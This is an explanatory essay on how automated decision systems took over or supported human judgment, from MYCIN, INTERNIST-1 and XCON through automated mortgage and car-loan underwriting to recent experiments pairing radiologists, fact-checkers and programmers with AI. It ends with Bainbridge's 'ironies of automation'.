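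One of its rules, in plain English, is that if an organism is Gram-positive (it holds a purple dye used to sort bacteria), round, and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence (0.7) that it is a streptococcus. The 0.7 is a *certainty factor*, a specialist's estimate of how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, on a scale from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

Suppose the laboratory is sure of the stain and the shape, but only 0.8 sure of the chains. MYCIN takes the lowest of the three certainties, 0.8, and multiplies it by the rule's strength, 0.7, which gives 0.56 for streptococcus. Suppose a second rule, about where in the body the organism was growing, supports streptococcus with a strength of 0.4. The program adds 0.4 of the remaining 0.44, which raises the total to about 0.74. It repeats this for other organisms, then looks for drugs that cover the likely ones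 and that the patient can safely take. Along the way it asks the doctor for any facts the rules need, and the doctor can ask it to justify the result.

A certainty factor is not a probability, so a strength of 0.7 for streptococcus does not leave 0.3 to share among the other organisms. The method for combining rules was also a convenient approximation. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999), a commentary on the paper that introduced certainty factors, describes MYCIN as a forerunner of more rigorous methods based on networks of probabilities. But the approximation only had to be accurate enough to choose the right drugs, which the Stanford team could test.

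### Better marks than the specialists

In an earlier test, the judges knew which advice came from the program, and they disagreed with one another about the best treatment. Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, addressed the first problem by mixing the program's prescriptions with people's and not telling the judges which were which. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked chose ten difficult past cases of meningitis, an infection around the brain and spinal cord. The cases included bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a junior doctor and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had received, for a total of ten prescriptions per case.

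Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions, in random order and a standard format, without knowing that a computer had written any of them. They rated each prescription as equivalent to their own, an acceptable alternative, or unacceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings | Cases accepted by most judges (of 10) | Cases in which treatment missed a treatable organism |
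|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Five specialists | 42.5–62.5% (average 55.5%) | 3–5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Junior doctor | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN ranked first, but it beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, and there were only ten cases. The statistical test showed that the ten prescribers differed from one another, but one weak medical student could account for most of that difference. The results suggest that MYCIN was about as good as the specialists. It also prescribed fewer drugs than the doctors who had treated the patients. Those doctors never missed an organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the cases, and in six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough.

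The judges still disagreed with one another. For one patient, four of them would have given penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four marked that as unacceptable, so probably no one could have earned a perfect score. The researchers also compared MYCIN alone with doctors alone. Since the program was meant to advise doctors, testing doctors with and without its advice would have been more relevant.

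Doctors never used MYCIN in routine care. Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had described it as working only in a research setting, and three years later Yu and colleagues still listed its acceptability to doctors, effect on patients, cost and legal implications as open questions. It also faced considerable practical obstacles, because it ran on a research computer, needed somebody to type in each patient's details, and covered only a few kinds of infection. The doctor would still have had to sign the prescription. *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987), an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, found that few, if any, other medical programs had an active role as consultants to physicians.

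### The demise of the Greek Oracle

A more ambitious medical program, INTERNIST-1, began by making full diagnoses and ended up as something closer to a reference book for doctors. In the early 1970s, Jack Myers, a physician at the University of Pittsburgh, and the computer scientist Harry Pople set out to cover all of internal medicine. Randolph Miller, who joined them as a medical student, later described the project in *A History of the INTERNIST-1 and Quick Medical Reference* (Miller, 2010).

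The program held a profile of each disease, with 85 findings on average and two numbers for each finding. One number showed how strongly the finding suggested the disease, and the other showed how often patients with the disease had it. For alcoholic hepatitis, jaundice scored 1 out of 5 on the first because the disease is an unusual cause of jaundice, and 3 out of 5 on the second because about half of patients with the disease have it. A volunteer needed two to four weeks to write one profile, based on 50 to 250 journal articles, and the whole collection has taken about 50 person-years of work. The profiles stayed current for longer than advice on treatment, which was MYCIN's subject, because the signs of an untreated disease change slowly, while treatment advice goes out of date within a few years.

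INTERNIST-1's diagnoses were often impressive. Miller, Pople and Myers (1982), in *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine*, tested the program on hard cases from a medical journal. They also reported that it had no good way to represent how severe a finding was or the order in which symptoms had appeared. That order can matter in diagnosis, since pain that starts around the navel and moves to the lower right abdomen within hours strongly suggests appendicitis.

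The consultation itself was a bigger problem. The doctor had to translate the case into the program's vocabulary of 5,000 findings, type them in and wait, which took 60 to 90 minutes. Only people with an account on a grant-funded computer at Stanford could run the program. In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) argued that developers had caused some of these problems by choosing too ambitious a model of what such a program should do. In the Greek Oracle model, the doctor gives the program the facts of a case and receives an answer. As Miller later put it, few doctors lose all their diagnostic abilities when they meet a difficult case, so they seldom need an oracle.

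Miller and his colleagues therefore rebuilt the project in the 1980s as Quick Medical Reference, or QMR. It used the same disease profiles but ran on a personal computer and answered smaller questions in seconds or minutes. A doctor could ask which findings would best confirm a suspected disease. The doctor could also enter a diagnosis and see which of the patient's findings it explained, which expected findings were missing, and what to check next. Given a fever, a heart murmur, a slightly enlarged spleen and a low red-cell count, QMR listed 135 possibilities for the doctor to narrow down, with an infection of the heart's lining at the top.

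The developers deliberately moved from automation towards augmentation. But Miller and Masarie were explaining the failure of their first system while promoting their second, QMR, and a faster and cheaper program might have won more users whatever its philosophy. QMR did not dominate the field either. In *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, Miller (1994) conceded that no single diagnostic system was in widespread use, although he added that many simpler ones were by then everywhere.

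### Fifty orders

Digital Equipment Corporation, a large American computer maker, let its customers choose from hundreds of components, so nearly every machine it sold was different. Customers often ordered incompatible parts or left out parts they needed. Employees called technical editors checked and corrected each order and wrote assembly instructions, but they could not keep up. Digital had tried several times to write an ordinary program for the job and failed. In December 1978 it turned to John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who built an expert system called R1, which Digital later renamed XCON.

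*The Formative Years* (McDermott, 1981) describes how XCON grew. The first version had 250 rules and could handle simple orders. McDermott guessed that it contained about half the knowledge it needed, but by September 1979 it had 750 rules, because the special cases required twice as much knowledge as the basic task. Each time XCON made a mistake, an expert explained what was wrong, and the explanation usually led to several new rules. Digital also had no single description of its 420 components, and much of the information was on paper, so compiling it took about three person-months.

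Digital then tested XCON on its 50 most recent orders. The stated purpose was to find out whether XCON was good enough to use in place of human experts. Six experts spent eight hours checking the first order, two hours on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and ten of them concerned details that human configurers never worked out. The experts thought XCON was good enough, and Digital began using it regularly in January 1980.

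XCON is therefore a poor example of augmentation turning into automation, because Digital never wanted an adviser. But it shows how much human work can remain after a decision is automated. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside the company, Polit (1984) reports that a group of Digital engineers needed about a year, and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon, before they could maintain the system themselves. By then it had about 1,000 rules, and it grew to 2,500 as its use expanded to every VAX-11 computer that Digital made in the United States. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, it had processed 80,000 orders by 1986, with 95 to 98 percent accuracy, and was saving an estimated $25 million a year, although rewriting its rules was expensive. People now maintained the rules instead of checking parts lists, though most of them were not the people who had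 done the checking.

### From "accept" to accepted

In *Automated Decision Making Comes of Age* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2005), Thomas Davenport and Jeanne Harris call the office decision-support tools of the 1970s "intelligence augmentation tools." They explain that these tools never caught on as widely as software for routine transactions because they usually needed skilled users and were not connected to the systems that carried out decisions. A manager would study the analysis in one program, decide, and enter the decision in another. This was inconvenient, but it also meant that no decision took effect until the manager entered it.

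The newer systems closed that gap by putting the decision into the normal flow of work. In CIO's *Decision Evolution*, Davenport describes them as the children of expert systems, which supplied the rules, and decision support, which supplied the statistics. He found them mostly where firms had to make frequent, structured decisions very quickly with information already online, especially in finance. Andrews (2005), in a blog post on *"no touch" service*, highlighted Davenport's phrase for the goal of processing that no human hand touches, with people handling the exceptions. In an interview with Power (2007), Davenport said that only the word "support" in "decision support system" was becoming obsolete.

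Lending shows how this happened. *Credit scoring* turns a borrower's record into a number that predicts repayment, based on how earlier borrowers with similar records behaved. Psychologists had been reporting since the 1950s that simple formulas often predict at least as well as experts. In 1992 Freddie Mac, one of two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from American lenders, published a study showing that general credit scores predicted mortgage default well, and it urged lenders to use them in assessing applications. The score was then advice to the person assessing the application, but it later became one of the inputs to Freddie Mac's own software, Loan Prospector, which went on general release in 1995.

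For most ordinary mortgages, Loan Prospector returned one of two answers, "accept" or "caution". An application marked "caution" went to a human underwriter, who assessed the loan's risk and could still approve it. *Credit and Housing Price Effects of Automated Underwriting Adoption* (Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, 2025) reports that in the first half of 1997, lenders put fewer than a quarter of eligible loans through Loan Prospector or its rival from Fannie Mae, the other big mortgage buyer. Many found the systems expensive, at around $400 for an approval in 1995. Then a rush of refinancing in 1998 brought in more applications than their underwriters could handle, and usage rose to just over 60 percent by 2001. Some lenders reported running every application through the software and sending underwriters only those it did not accept.

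Once lenders worked this way, "accept" was still called advice but was in effect a decision. However, the percentages count loans that went through the systems, including those that a person then reviewed, so they do not show the share of loans decided without a person.

The software also changed what lenders decided. Fannie Mae's early version mainly automated its existing manual guidelines, while Freddie Mac's used new statistical rules. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan could therefore compare the first users of each, before and after 1994, on loans to borrowers with similar incomes in the same postal district. With the new rules, the share of loans above two and a half times the borrower's income rose by about two percentage points, from an average of 22 percent. They estimated that automation itself saved only about four days per application. The extra borrowing pushed up house prices, which illustrates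 Dekker and Woods's warning that a machine does not simply take a person's place and leave everything else unchanged.

The new rules were also secret, so a lender could use Loan Prospector but not see how it reached its answers. The decision therefore moved from the underwriter to the software, and from the lender to Freddie Mac, where a few people now set standards for lenders across the country. The bank's remaining underwriters had not taken on the work of setting those standards.

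### Why doctors kept the decision

Accuracy doesn't explain which of these systems were adopted. MYCIN matched specialists in a blind evaluation but went unused, while XCON was put into use soon after making a dozen mistakes in 50 orders.

The volume of cases explains more. XCON's rules and component descriptions were costly to produce, but Digital could reuse them on tens of thousands of orders. A mortgage lender in a refinancing boom had the same incentive to build a reusable system. In the early 1990s Countrywide, a large lender, could not find enough qualified underwriters, so it built an expert system by watching the ones it had. By contrast, a hospital sees few meningitis cases that puzzle its doctors, and each is urgent for a different reason.

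Volume also affects whether the inputs are digital. Digital Equipment Corporation's component data was largely on paper, and the company paid to convert it because it would need the same descriptions for every order. Lenders could get credit records from agencies that already kept them for everyone. A patient's symptoms were new each time, and a busy doctor had to type them in, so each consultation with INTERNIST-1 took an hour or more.

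Quick feedback helped XCON, because a part that didn't fit would be found by the time somebody tried to install it. Mortgages fit this explanation less well, since borrowers may take years to default. But a default is a clear event, and a lender can count thousands of them. MYCIN's judges, by contrast, could not agree on the right prescription even after studying the case. The speed of feedback may therefore matter less than whether everyone can recognise an error, and a large number of past results can make up for a long wait.

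Liability is the hardest of these to assess, because none of the evaluations tested it. If XCON left out a cable, Digital paid for it. A mortgage lender could pass on the risk by selling loans to Freddie Mac, but it could sell certain loans only if Freddie Mac's own software had approved them, so following the software was safer for the lender. A doctor who followed MYCIN would still have been responsible to the patient for the result, and had no similar way to pass the risk to Stanford, where MYCIN was developed. This probably made doctors want to keep the decision, but they would have kept it anyway because they lacked the time and computers to use such systems.

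Gorry and Scott Morton's theory fits these cases fairly well. Configuring computers and approving ordinary mortgages became structured tasks, and machines took them over. But the theory leaves out the cost of structuring them, which firms paid where they could use the result many times and tolerate the mistakes.

### Lending in 2025 and 2026

American lenders still send exceptions to people. Johnson and Tzur-Ilan, in a 2026 revision of their paper, put the share of US mortgages underwritten with Fannie Mae's or Freddie Mac's system at about two-thirds in 2023, about the same as the systems' reported usage in 2001. The measures differ slightly, and lenders also use other software, but there is little sign of a steady move towards full automation.

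Car loans vary much more from lender to lender. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, describes a process in which software approves an application, rejects it, or refers it to a credit analyst if it falls outside the limits for automatic approval or its data is incomplete or inconsistent. The analyst can call the dealer, ask for documents and notice that a stated income is implausible for the job. However, the analyst does not see all the factors behind the software's recommendation, and so cannot judge the software itself.

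Official data on loans that lenders have bundled and sold to investors records whether a person or a machine underwrote each one. Ford Credit, Capital One and CarMax relied almost entirely on machines. Toyota and Honda used both, Nissan's analysts handled more than half of its loans, and Fifth Third Bank used only people. These shares hardly changed between 2018 and 2022, although the technology improved considerably. This suggests that lenders don't automatically shift from human to machine underwriting as the technology improves.

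Khoei thinks some lenders keep analysts partly as insurance against conditions that are new to the software, and tested the idea using the Covid-19 pandemic. At Nissan and Volkswagen, the chance of automatic underwriting jumped at certain credit scores, so borrowers just above those scores were more often assessed by software than very similar borrowers just below them. Before the pandemic, the two methods produced similar default rates. Afterwards, automatically approved loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year. Only 0.3 percent of all the loans in the sample defaulted within a year, so that estimate is suspiciously large, and its direction is more believable than its size. In a separate comparison of whole lenders, the fully automated ones also did worse than those that used both software and analysts.

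The analysts had responded by approving smaller loans for shorter periods, while the software kept applying rules based on earlier years. Lenders that used both methods shifted only a few loans to their analysts, because the analysts were already busy and hiring more was slow. Lenders that had automated nearly everything had even fewer people to turn to.

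## When does a person with a machine do better than the machine alone?

During the pandemic, the car lenders that used both software and analysts did better than those that had automated nearly everything. Analysts can correct the software's mistakes, but they can also overrule it when it is right. Whether they improve the results depends on how often they do each, and on how good the software is.

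### The break-even point

Suppose a machine gives the right answer with probability *a*. A person reviews every answer, corrects a share *r* of the wrong ones and spoils a share *s* of the right ones. Together they are right with probability *a*(1 − *s*) + *r*(1 − *a*), which is the right answers that the person left alone plus the wrong ones that the person corrected. This is higher than *a* only if

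*r*(1 − *a*) > *s* × *a*, or equivalently *a* < *r* / (*r* + *s*).

A person who corrects 30 percent of errors and spoils 5 percent of right answers therefore breaks even with a machine that is right 0.30/0.35, or 85.7 percent, of the time. In 1,000 cases, the same person has these effects on four different machines:

| Machine's accuracy | Errors the person corrects | Right answers the person spoils | Net change |
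|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90 of 300 | 35 of 700 | +55 |
| 80% | 60 of 200 | 40 of 800 | +20 |
| 90% | 30 of 100 | 45 of 900 | −15 |
| 98% | 6 of 20 | 49 of 980 | −43 |

The person is equally skilled in every row. A better machine simply leaves fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil.

The person helps as long as *r*/*s* is greater than the odds that the machine is right. The lending software in the earlier example was right 980 times in 1,000, which is odds of 49 to 1. The careful officer overturned 15 of the 20 bad recommendations and only 5 of the 980 good ones, so *r*/*s* was about 147, and the officer made ten more right decisions than the software alone would have. The officer who overturned 20 at random was equally likely to overturn a good recommendation and a bad one, so *r*/*s* was 1. That officer could improve only on software that was wrong more than half the time.

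*Complementarity*, in which a person and a machine together do better than either does alone, is harder to achieve than beating the machine alone. Suppose the person in the table is right 80 percent of the time without help. With the 70 percent machine, the pair is right 75.5 percent of the time, which is better than the machine alone but worse than the person alone.

The model counts all mistakes equally. If approving a bad loan costs a bank ten times as much as refusing a good one, and all the software's mistakes are bad approvals, the break-even point for the same person rises from 85.7 to 98.4 percent. The model also leaves out the person's time and anything the person does besides overruling answers, such as choosing the question. *r* and *s* will probably change when the machine does, because a better machine's remaining errors may be harder to spot and people may check it less carefully.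 The averages can also hide groups of cases in which the person helps a lot.

### Formulas and broken legs

Researchers were comparing people's predictions with those of formulas long before computers were available. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men paroled from Illinois prisons. He listed 21 facts about each man, such as his age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole, much worse at predicting who would fail, and left many cases undecided.

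Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, take this to be the earliest such comparison. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted students' first-year grades using test scores, school records, an eight-page personal form and an interview. An equation using only one aptitude test and the school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men.

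Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, collected about 20 of these studies in a 1954 book, and in every one the formula did at least as well as the person. He had counted one study as a win for the person, but its statistics turned out to be inflated. Grove later led a review of 136 studies, covering diagnoses, job performance, bankruptcies and violence, among other things. Formulas were clearly better in 64, people were clearly better in 8, and the other 64 were roughly ties. "Clearly" meant a gap about the size of the one between 60 and 50 percent right. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, the full report of that review, Grove, Zald and colleagues put the formulas' average advantage at about 10 percent. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* cites a survey of psychology, medicine, forensics and finance in which the advantage was small but consistent, about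 an eighth of a standard deviation.

Meehl himself gave the best-known reply. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight. Somebody who knows that the professor broke a leg this morning should ignore the formula. A formula is unlikely to include broken legs because they are too rare to show up in the data, but a person recognises at once that one matters. The credit analyst who notices that a stated income is implausible for the job has found the same kind of exception.

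This is a good argument for letting people overrule formulas, but it works only if they can tell which facts, like a broken leg, should change the prediction. In most of the studies Grove reviewed, people had more information than the formula but seldom predicted better than it did. Experience made little difference either. They probably did spot some real exceptions, but treating ordinary facts as exceptions cancelled the gain.

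However, most of these comparisons set a person alone against a formula alone, so they do not measure how well people correct a formula whose answer they can see. When colleagues objected that sensible practitioners use both methods, Grove and Meehl replied that this avoids the practical question. If the formula favours parole and the psychiatrist opposes it, the board can't follow both. Several researchers have proposed that people choose which facts matter and leave a formula to combine them into a prediction.

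### Chess with a computer

Chess players kept working with computers as the computers overtook them. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1998, in León, Spain, Kasparov played the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov in a new kind of match called advanced chess, in which both players could consult a computer. A month earlier, Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. With computers, they drew 3–3. Kasparov thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games are not much evidence, and because no computer played alone, the match couldn't show whether a grandmaster with a computer was stronger than the computer.

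A 2005 "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess came closer to testing that. It was open to any combination of people and computers, including computers alone. In a 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov recalled that teams of people and machines beat even the strongest computers, and that Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the tournament using three computers. They were rated roughly 1,000 points below grandmasters, a gap at which the weaker player almost never wins a game.

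So the winners contributed skill at running the programs rather than better chess judgement. They directed the programs to look deeply into particular positions and compared the results. Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong player with a machine and a worse one. The break-even condition suggests why this might work. Chess programs in 2005 still had weaknesses, and different programs had different ones, so a disagreement between two of them was an easy way to see where an error might be. Cramton and Stephen could correct errors without second-guessing every good move. But people have since built a great deal of theory on this one tournament.

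The programs gained hundreds more rating points over the next decade. Teams still seemed to have an advantage in a 2014 freestyle event. According to the writer Kevin Kelly, they won 53 games and programs playing alone won 42, though those totals depend partly on how many of each entered. By the late 2010s, few strong players believed that a person could improve a leading program's play by overruling its moves. It is hard to say exactly when teams lost their advantage, because nobody seems to have entered the same program on the same hardware every year, with and without a person.

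Correspondence chess players have days to think about each move and are allowed to use computers. In the world championship finals of the early 2020s, nearly every game was a draw, so people have very little room left to contribute. This fits the view that they no longer add strength, but it doesn't quite prove it, since two sides that are both too good to lose will draw whether or not the people are contributing.

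Chess offers unusually little room for human help because everything relevant to the best move is on the board, and the program has access to all of it. A doctor or a loan officer may have information that the machine lacks, so the date when human help stopped mattering in chess is a poor guide to when it will stop mattering in medicine or lending.

### What happens on average

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. They reported differences as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages in standard deviations. On average, people with AI performed considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23).

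The average combines gains and losses. People working with the AI beat both people alone and the AI alone when people were the better of the two (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). One group of researchers tested people on several tasks with the same design and an AI that was 73 percent accurate on each. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, still below the AI's 73 percent. In identifying birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

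Since the AI was equally accurate on both tasks, the difference came from *r* and *s*. To gain 17 points on birds, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's errors, and more if they spoiled any right answers. On hotel reviews, if they corrected 30 percent of its errors, they must have spoiled about 17 percent of its right answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves. This is plausible but somewhat discouraging, because it implies that people lose the ability to supervise a machine at about the point where they most want its help.

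The type of task mattered too. Choosing from a fixed set of options brought losses (*g* = −0.27), while open-ended creation, such as producing a text or an image, brought an apparent gain (*g* = 0.19). Only 34 of the 370 measurements concerned creative tasks, and the gain was not statistically significant, although the difference between the two types of task was. Creative work may suit pairs because a person can supply an idea and leave the machine to fill in the routine parts. In nearly all the decision tasks, the person and the machine each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the machine in advance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or why it had reached its answer, made no detectable difference.

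Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), that covers only generative AI, which produces text and images. They found 420 papers, with almost no overlap with the first set. People with AI again did better than people without it (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers, so it is not good evidence that this shortfall has grown since 2024. AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

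Unlike in the earlier results, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, and explanations from the AI went with larger gains over people working alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as leads for future experiments, because studies that divide the work may differ from the others in many other ways. The update includes only peer-reviewed experiments, which take time to appear, so most probably tested models well behind those of late 2026.

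### Why good advice didn't help radiologists

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment designed to find out which human mistakes lead to the average loss. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Sometimes they saw only the image, and sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI program's estimate of the probability of each condition, or both. The researchers compared the radiologists' answers with the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

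The AI program was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. But it saw only the image, while the radiologists could also use the clinical history, which made their readings about 4 percent more accurate. A statistical formula that optimally combined their readings with the program's estimates did better than the program alone. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, their own moved 18 percent closer to them, but their diagnoses did not become more accurate on average.

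The AI's advice helped when the program predicted with high confidence that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was uncertain, and these gains and losses cancelled out. Agarwal and colleagues traced this to two mistakes by the radiologists. The first was giving the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. That mistake alone would have reduced the benefit of good advice, but not eliminated it.

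The radiologists' second mistake was to treat the AI's prediction as independent evidence, although it was based on the same X-ray they had looked at. If a faint shadow makes a radiologist slightly suspicious and the program then reports a probability of 40 percent, much of that 40 percent may come from the shadow the radiologist has already taken into account. Counting it again makes the radiologist too suspicious, so the extra information can worsen their judgement and lead them to send a healthy patient for further tests.

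The researchers then worked out who should read each X-ray, given how the radiologists actually behaved. The best arrangement gave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see its estimates, and few to a radiologist with AI assistance. Even when a missed diagnosis was assumed to be extremely harmful, radiologists took part in only about half the cases. If the radiologists had combined the evidence correctly, far more cases would have gone to a radiologist and the AI together.

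This is stronger evidence than most laboratory studies offer, because the participants were professionals doing something close to their normal job. But the program dates from 2019, and the radiologists practised on only fifty examples beforehand. A hospital that used one program for years might train its staff to do better, and 48 percent of the radiologists improved with assistance even without such training. In an interview with Krass (2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested training the AI on what people are not already looking at, so that its advice repeats less of what they know.

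### The same people with a better machine

Under the break-even condition, a pair that beats one machine can lose to a better one, even if the person behaves the same way. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) provides a rough test. In its fact-checking experiment, 1,501 Americans judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Each participant saw the probability that GPT-4o assigned to the statement being true, and could also search the web. GPT-4o was a leading OpenAI model when the experiment took place in 2024.

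Participants beat the model where its estimates were least certain. When it gave a statement a 50 percent chance of being true, they got 62 percent right. When its estimates were more confident, they would have done better to agree with it. Unlike the radiologists, they gave the AI's estimates roughly the right weight, but they were far too confident in their own. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29 percent were true.

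The researchers then estimated what would happen if the same people worked with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026 that could search the web itself.

| Arrangement | GPT-4o | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Model decides every case | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| People decide every case, with the model's estimate | 74.1% | 83.0% |
| Model decides when confident, people decide the rest | 75.7% | 86.7% |
| Share of cases sent to people in that last arrangement | 45.5% | 13.9% |

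Giving people the final say did not hurt performance with GPT-4o and may have improved it slightly, but with GPT-5.6 Sol it lowers performance by more than three percentage points. Web access doesn't fully explain the drop, because the people also do worse than a version of Sol without it.

The Sol figures are predictions, not the results of a new trial. They assume that people would respond to a given probability from the newer model just as they did to the same probability from GPT-4o. People who knew that Sol was better might defer to it more, which would narrow the gap. The accuracy figures are also a little off because some of the official answers are wrong or ambiguous. The researchers checked 20 of Sol's apparent errors and found this problem in 12 of them.

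Even so, the table shows fairly clearly that the advantage of keeping people in the decision shrinks as models improve, and in this task it almost disappears. Help from a model still makes people more accurate, and GPT-5.6 Sol helps them more than GPT-4o did. But an organisation that follows the most accurate arrangement will send people fewer than a third as many cases as before, without anybody having decided that people should matter less.

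### Dividing cases and pooling answers

In both experiments, people added more by taking some cases entirely than by reviewing all of them. When Agarwal and colleagues divided cases between participants and GPT-4o, nearly all the benefit came from choosing who would decide each case. Together, participants and the model got 74.9 percent right if participants could see the model's estimates for their share of the cases, and 74.7 percent if they could not.

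The cardiologist Eric Topol and the AI researcher Pranav Rajpurkar took a similar view, calling for a clear separation between the work of radiologists and that of AI systems (Radiological Society of North America [RSNA], 2025). Rajpurkar, who also worked on the radiology experiment, said the profession was "stuck between distrust and dependence".

The weakness of dividing cases is that the machine's own confidence determines which ones reach a person. If the professor breaks a leg and the formula's data don't include the injury, its confidence stays at 90 percent and the case never goes to anyone who would notice. The method works well when low confidence flags a likely error, but badly for errors like the one in Meehl's example. Khoei's car lenders had this problem in the pandemic.

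Another approach is to have people and machines answer separately and then pool their answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that mixed doctors with AI models were more accurate than doctors alone or AI alone, because the two made systematically different errors, which tended to cancel out. Adding one AI model to a group of doctors helped, as did adding one doctor to a group of models.

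This is real complementarity, and the most encouraging of the recent results. Pooling also avoids the problem the radiologists failed to overcome, because no doctor has to judge how far to trust a machine. But it gives each doctor only a vote. Like the old proposal that people choose the facts and a formula combine them, pooling makes good use of human knowledge partly by taking the final decision away from any one person. So evidence that people can improve a machine's results is not always evidence that they should make the final decision.

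### Testing the pair

Most AI benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, measure the machine alone. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson and his co-author Andreas Haupt object to this. According to *UpBench* (2025), they propose that researchers also run "centaur evaluations", in which people and AI systems solve tasks together. ("Centaur", after the creature that is half human and half horse, is a common name for a chess player who works with a computer.) Their argument has some force, because a developer who can only measure what a model does by itself has little reason to work on anything else.

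Luo, Ni and colleagues (2025) built *CentaurEval*, a benchmark of this kind for programming. They took ordinary problems and added difficulties that they expected an AI model to fail on, such as vague requirements, diagrams, undocumented old code and business rules. Then they added enough tedious work to slow down anybody programming by hand. AI models alone solved 0.67 percent of the tasks, 45 experienced programmers alone solved 18.89 percent, and the programmers with AI solved 31.11 percent. The crucial idea came sometimes from the programmer and sometimes from the AI.

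This fills a gap in the 2024 averages, which left out tasks that neither side can do alone. However, people could hardly fail this test, because the researchers kept a problem only if their baseline model solved no more than 5 percent of its variations and every other model they tried solved no more than 10 percent. When a machine is almost never right, a person can spoil very few correct answers, so the break-even condition favours nearly any competent person. The benchmark shows that programmers and AI can accomplish more together on problems of this kind, but it does not measure how common such problems are in a programmer's week.

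An employer would want to know that proportion, which changes with every new model. The models that failed these tasks date from 2025. If Luo and colleagues repeated their selection with models from late 2026, they might have to replace many of the tasks with harder ones. The remaining tasks would still show that AI needs a person, however few there were. A more informative benchmark would test each new model on the same sample of ordinary work, with and without a person, and report how many errors the person corrected and how many right answers the person changed to wrong ones.

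## Why do people stop checking machines that are usually right?

A benchmark of people working with machines measures how many errors people catch on the day of the test. They may catch fewer after six months with a machine that is nearly always right. The break-even calculation treated *r*, the share of a machine's errors that a person corrects, as fixed, but there are several reasons to expect *r* to fall.

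### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known explanation in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She considered industrial plants where computers controlled a process and a human operator stood by in case of trouble. She argued that automating the easy parts of such a job makes the remaining parts harder.

The problem starts when designers see operators as unreliable and automate as much of their work as they can. The operators are left with whatever the designers couldn't automate, as Licklider observed in 1960. Bainbridge later examined the two duties that usually remain: watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

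Taking over requires practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few adjustments, while a beginner overcorrects and makes the output swing around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may perform like a beginner. The operator then can't easily tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from clumsy handling. A takeover also calls for more skill than normal operation, because something has usually already gone wrong.

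Taking over from the machine also requires knowing what the process is doing at that moment. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to learn how the process was behaving. Someone who has only been watching has to act in an emergency without that preparation. The first people to monitor automated plants were former manual operators, and Bainbridge also worried that their successors would never have the same skills.

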